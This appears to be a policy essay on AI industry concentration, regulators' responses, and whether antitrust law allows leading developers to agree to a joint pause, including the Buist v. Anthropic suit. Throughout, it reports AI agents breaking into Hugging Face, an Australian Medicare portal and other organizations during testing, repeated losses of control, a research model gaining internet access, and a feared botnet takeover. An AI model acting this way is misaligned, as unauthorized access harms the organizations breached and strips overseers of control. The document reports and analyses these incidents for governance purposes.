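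The summer's hacking incidents were the first test of the new powers. Besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

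In early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. Five months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission had not opened a formal case, even though it knew which two companies to question and both had admitted what happened.

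Part of the difficulty is legal. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the Act covers internal testing matters beyond these cases because a developer's most capable models are often unreleased.

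The Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawing a company's models from the market, may also be the hardest to use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dominate the market for AI agents, and they know that withdrawing two of the three companies' models would disrupt many European businesses.

### The cryptography request

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models found, and they say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

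This is the best recent example of how concentration can make coordination easy. The agency reportedly had to approach only two companies, and both had already come forward. Within days, they issued a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, saying they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But the statement announced no pause, so the government seems to have got the companies' attention but not everything it asked for.

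The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). The US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method, offer some support for this view. Sastry and colleagues cite them as an example of how hard it is to control an algorithm.

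Costs also support Goldwasser's view. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that one researcher and a Claude model had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, in 60 hours for about $100,000. Many governments and criminal groups could afford that once they had an equally good model. A pause at two companies might still give everyone else time to replace weak encryption, but only until other developers catch up.

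### Models outside the small group

Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so much of the AI that people can use comes from outside the three or four leading companies. Regulators have little control over a model once its parameters are public. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw it from the EU market, but that doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues point out that running an individual copy takes relatively little computing power, so officials would struggle to find the computers running them.

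They conclude that governments have to regulate the training of frontier models as well as their use. That works for developers within a government's reach. For models trained in China, American and European officials mostly have to rely on chip controls, which have the leaks already described. Concentration among American developers doesn't help with this, and strict rules that bind only those developers could push some users toward less restricted models.

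### Finding out late

Governments can't act on incidents they don't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By comparison, the public learned of the Hugging Face breach within a week because the victim noticed and announced it.

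California had trouble getting information even with subpoenas. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the summer's hacks (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October. The difference is large, though the two counts may use different definitions and a complaint gives only one side.

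The suit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. SB 53 may have been little help, because it defines a reportable loss of control as one that causes death or injury, and the known break-ins apparently caused neither. When the law requires a report, the developer must file it within 15 days of discovering the incident. But the report goes to California, so a foreign government would still depend on the developer or California to tell it that an AI agent had entered its systems.

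A few companies now know far more about frontier models than any government does, and a regulator with only three or four companies to compare has fewer ways to tell when one of them is leaving something out. Large developers are not necessarily more secretive than small ones would be, since a startup might hide an incident to survive.

### Lobbying and regulatory capture

AI developers' lobbying budgets have grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million to lobby the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent more than $24 million.

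Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. According to the newsletter Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections despite their funding, while groups favoring safety rules did well.

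The EU's AI Act is a documented case of a company getting changes it wanted. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way and included several changes OpenAI had proposed. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to OpenAI. The lobbying produced lighter rules rather than an exemption, since the final Act still put duties on general-purpose models, including some that the Commission is now enforcing.

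Export controls are a more worrying case. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier limits. In July, days after Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, the company announced that the government would grant the licenses. The timing doesn't prove that the meeting changed the policy, and officials argued that selling the chips would keep China dependent on American technology. But in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales, which gave the government a financial interest in exports it was supposed to regulate.

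Companies also lobby for stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company helped pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. He now wants independent testing of the largest models for four dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wants the government to be able to block a release. Anthropic has promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. Sastry and colleagues note that critics of licensing say it can create barriers to competition and opportunities for regulatory capture. A rule that applies only above a high threshold of computing power would spare small developers, but it would still burden a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

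In a November 2023 European Policy Centre commentary, Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun argued that voluntary safety agreements give dominant companies a privileged role in shaping regulation. The EU and California have since passed binding laws, so that role did not let the companies stop regulation altogether. Disagreement among the companies may have helped these laws pass. When Anthropic supports a bill that OpenAI's backers oppose, lawmakers hear from experts on both sides. If a single developer dominated, no rival would have the knowledge to contradict it.

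### Governments as customers

Governments increasingly buy AI from the companies they regulate. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to US federal agencies for $1. This fits the "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern, in which sellers charge little at first and more once customers would find it hard to switch. Even the Pentagon, which had the money and determination to replace Claude, needed months to do it. A smaller agency might hesitate to penalize a supplier whose software it uses every day.

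A government can also depend on a company for information about its models. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised concerns about cyberattacks in 2026, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access, but the agency had no right to it, according to Agence Europe. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access. An EU regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model.

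## Agreements between leading developers and antitrust law

Leading developers could also agree to restrain themselves without government action. Formal models of AI races suggest that rivals can hold each other back if they can see when the others stop. It is also easier to bring three or four companies together than all 47 developers of language models. In September 2026 the leading American developers publicly discussed slowing down together, and four of their customers sued them within a week.

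### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Two of these companies have safety policies that take competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the rival. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

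In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The February 2026 version dropped that general promise and separates the precautions Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

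A clause like OpenAI's becomes less dependable as rivals multiply. If each rival has a 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three rivals and 61 percent with nine. Anthropic's condition depends more on how close the race is. Three evenly matched developers could each decide that they weren't in the lead, and none would have to delay.

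These policies are good evidence that developers expect rivalry to weaken their precautions, but weaker evidence that it already has, since a developer that wanted to move fast for its own reasons could also blame a rival. Emails seen by the New York Times suggest that OpenAI did rush. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that executives called for faster testing months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. Fear of falling behind is a likely reason, but a company with a product to sell might hurry even without rivals.

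### From an essay to a lawsuit

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Within weeks, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent this. The public statement *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported.

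Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned the idea into a plan on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and because the agents behind the Hugging Face breach had pursued their goal with alarming persistence. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

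Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. The current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
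2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The second step raised the legal problem. Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, responded favorably to the essay the day it appeared.

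Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The customers sued on September 18.

OpenAI then paused again, for its own reasons. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

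### How antitrust law treats a pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade, so a court first looks for an agreement. A developer that pauses by itself does not break this law, even if it hopes its rivals will follow, because it has made no agreement with them.

If there is an agreement, the way courts judge it depends on its type. They judge most agreements between competitors case by case, under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few types outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output.

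A joint pause by leading AI developers closely resembles an agreement to limit output. If every cement maker in a region agreed to close its plants for a month, customers would have less cement to buy and no rival to turn to. Customers who wanted a better AI model would be in the same position if the leading developers agreed not to release one for six months.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output outright because they are so likely to harm competition. The Court made an exception in that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. It weighed the limits' harms and benefits, and the college sports association that had imposed them still lost. AI developers could argue that safe frontier models also need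 joint rules, but their argument is weaker because each of them already sells models without such an agreement.

Developers might not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds even under case-by-case review. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to shoddy engineering and endanger the public, which is a race-to-the-bottom argument. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favor of competition, and that judges could not reconsider that choice for an industry where competition might be dangerous.

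Under the ruling, developers can instead argue that an agreement makes competition work better. For example, they could adopt a common safety test so that customers can compare their models. This argument would justify joint testing much more easily than a joint pause.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers than with engineers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought anything from them. A company's lawyers still have to consider that customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and that state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

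Suppose a joint slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less a month to 10 million people for a year. They would lose $240 million, and the damages would be triple that, or $720 million. A court could make any one of the companies pay the whole amount. With these invented figures, the damages would be 720 times the maximum fine for one violation of California's AI safety law.

### Four versions of a pause

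*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Under it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. Researchers investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

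The scheme comes in four versions, with very different legal risks.

| Version | Do rivals promise each other anything? | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | No | Low | Rivals can carry on |
| Developers sign an agreement to pause | Yes | High, since a court might ban it outright | Companies may not dare to sign |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Indirectly | Intermediate | One developer's failed test still stops the others |
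| The law requires tests and pauses | No, they obey the government | Very low | Congress has to act |

Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would help a pause hold because developers would trust it more. They would also make the pause easier to prosecute, because they prove that an agreement exists and set out its terms. Felstead considers the shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement. But courts have found conspiracies that ran through a middleman, as when Apple's separate contracts with publishers helped them raise e-book prices together.

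A legally safer contract might require a developer to pause only when its own model fails. But its rivals' models could easily have the same problem, since models from different companies share many of their errors. The developer that found the problem would then have to pause while the others carried on, unaware of it.

Amodei's first step avoids most of these difficulties. If each developer independently let in outside evaluators and published their findings, rivals could see who had slowed down without promising to slow down themselves. The evaluators would have to be careful about what they revealed, because sharing sensitive information about unreleased products can itself violate antitrust law. But they could probably confirm, without describing the model, that a company had stopped a training run.

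### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The defendants in the lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The four plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

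The complaint relies on public statements and press reports instead of leaked documents. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. If courts accept the argument about the waiver request, companies will have a reason not to ask publicly whether a safety agreement is legal.

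According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs also don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects companies that lobby together, even when they want rules that would hurt their competitors.

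The plaintiffs will probably find it hardest to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because competitors often act alike for independent reasons. Amodei made a proposal, the heads of three rival companies welcomed it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind held talks. None of this shows that anyone promised to delay a model, and Amodei wrote in his essay that limits on the pace of progress would still need government support. OpenAI's September pause also had an obvious internal cause.

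But the talks lasted several weeks, and the public knows little about their content. If the case reaches discovery, internal messages could show a much firmer understanding between the companies. The expense of discovery can discourage cooperation even if the companies eventually win.

### Should the companies get an exemption?

One argument for an antitrust exemption is that a developer achieves little by pausing alone. Anthropic wrote in June that a developer that paused by itself "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society time to decide what to do. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, but no developer stopped. Each would have had to trust that the others would stop too. If antitrust law forbids developers from making binding promises to each other, they can't create that trust, even if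 there are only a few of them.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at once (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The combination is worse than either request alone, because regulation could keep newcomers out while the exemption could let established companies stop competing with each other.

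Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. Republican senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption. The administration's "moat-digging" charge implies that the companies want protection from competitors, but President Trump objected for nearly the opposite reason, that strong regulation would bankrupt them. These objections conflict because the same rules are unlikely to both protect and ruin the same companies, though they could protect some developers and ruin others.

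The skeptics' best precedents come from the car industry. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases, regulators believed the companies had worked together to slow technology that protected the public.

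Slowing down together would also be profitable. In the simple contest model of a race, four firms that agreed to stop rushing would quadruple their profits, because they would share the same prize without paying for the race. A regulator therefore can't tell from an agreement to slow down whether the companies want safety, money, or both.

The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, has argued that competition reduces the risks of AI. The best evidence for this view comes from other industries, where firms caught in misconduct did significantly worse only if they had competitors. If developers agreed on one safety standard, they might all miss the same risks, and no rival would gain by pointing them out. Ribera's view matters legally because an American antitrust waiver would not bind the EU. European law also bans cartels, but it exempts agreements that improve products or technology and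 give consumers a fair share of the benefit.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman unintentionally supported this view by saying that OpenAI could start work without an exemption. If companies can already discuss safety, they need an exemption mainly for commitments about pace, which customers have most reason to fear.

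Developers can probably cooperate on safety testing without waiting for an antitrust waiver. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to share information about risks. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

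Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favorable answer doesn't stop customers from suing. A law on joint research spares companies triple damages if they notify the government of their project. But it probably wouldn't cover a pause, because it excludes most agreements that restrict participants' other research.

Felstead would start with official guidance. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and later opened a public inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain when officials would judge an agreement to pause case by case. The guidelines would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so they would probably encourage joint testing much more than a joint slowdown.

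Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. Such a law would also answer part of the skeptics' objection, because elected officials would set the pace instead of the companies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also wants Congress to legislate, and said social media companies had caused "innumerable harms" after promising to police themselves, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

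Congress has considered both approaches. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But no exemption was in force when the plaintiffs filed the *Buist* complaint. In December the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so developers could slow down together without an antitrust exemption. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

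### Talks without a shared limit

Having so few frontier developers clearly made it easier to start talking. Three competitors had been working together for weeks before the public knew, and the heads of the other leading companies answered Amodei's proposal within a day. A group of 47 companies would probably have struggled to do the same.

There is no public sign that the talks produced a shared limit on development. The nearest thing to an agreement came from the White House. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what President Trump called "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies committed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, accept independent audits and have a board committee at each company review progress.

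The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally" binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei had asked the government to help companies slow down, and 17 days later he signed this accord, which encouraged them to keep going. If the audits are thorough and the results are public, they could still provide some of the verification that a later agreement would need.

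Antitrust law does not fully explain why the companies have not agreed on a limit. They also faced a president who opposed regulation and wanted them to beat China, and each had a strong commercial reason to keep going. South Korea's phone companies allegedly coordinated for years despite antitrust law, but their interests aligned and they could check each other's customer numbers every day. AI developers have no comparable way to check each other's unreleased work.

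OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop without any agreement. The first lasted about two weeks and covered only some of its training, and the second lasted 11 days. A short break to repair a security problem sets a developer back much less than months of deliberate delay, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept the kind of slowdown Amodei proposed.

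### Developers outside the group

Competition from outsiders also limits how long an agreement between the leaders can delay the frontier. Suppose outsiders are six months behind, roughly the gap for open-weight models, and keep advancing at the normal speed. If the leaders slow to half speed, the outsiders catch up after a year. By then the leaders have made six months' worth of progress, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been. The delay is also six months if the leaders slow to three-quarters speed, in which case the outsiders catch up after two years, or if they stop completely, in which case the outsiders catch up after six months.

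An agreement that covers only the leaders can delay the frontier by at most their lead over the best outsider, which is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. If one of the leading companies stays out, the delay shrinks to the small gap between it and the others. Even a developer with few customers can undo the agreement by staying out, so a high combined market share isn't enough to make the agreement work.

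The real delay could be longer, because outsiders learn from the leaders' methods and model outputs and might slow down once they have nobody to follow. Chinese developers also have much less computing power than American ones. Export controls could give an American agreement more time, provided Chinese developers don't make up the shortfall through smuggling and rented data centers.

The leaders could also invite outsiders to join, but the group would lose the advantage of being small. Chinese developers would be the most important additions, but American evaluators are unlikely to get free access to their offices, which is why Amodei's third step relies on governments.

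Competitors outside an agreement make it harder to judge whether leading companies that agree to slow down are trying to protect their market position. A voluntary slowdown helps those competitors catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a monopoly. It can protect the leaders' position only if the government slows the outsiders too, through strict rules or limits on chips. But the leaders need the same measures for a slowdown to last longer than their lead, even if safety is their only motive.
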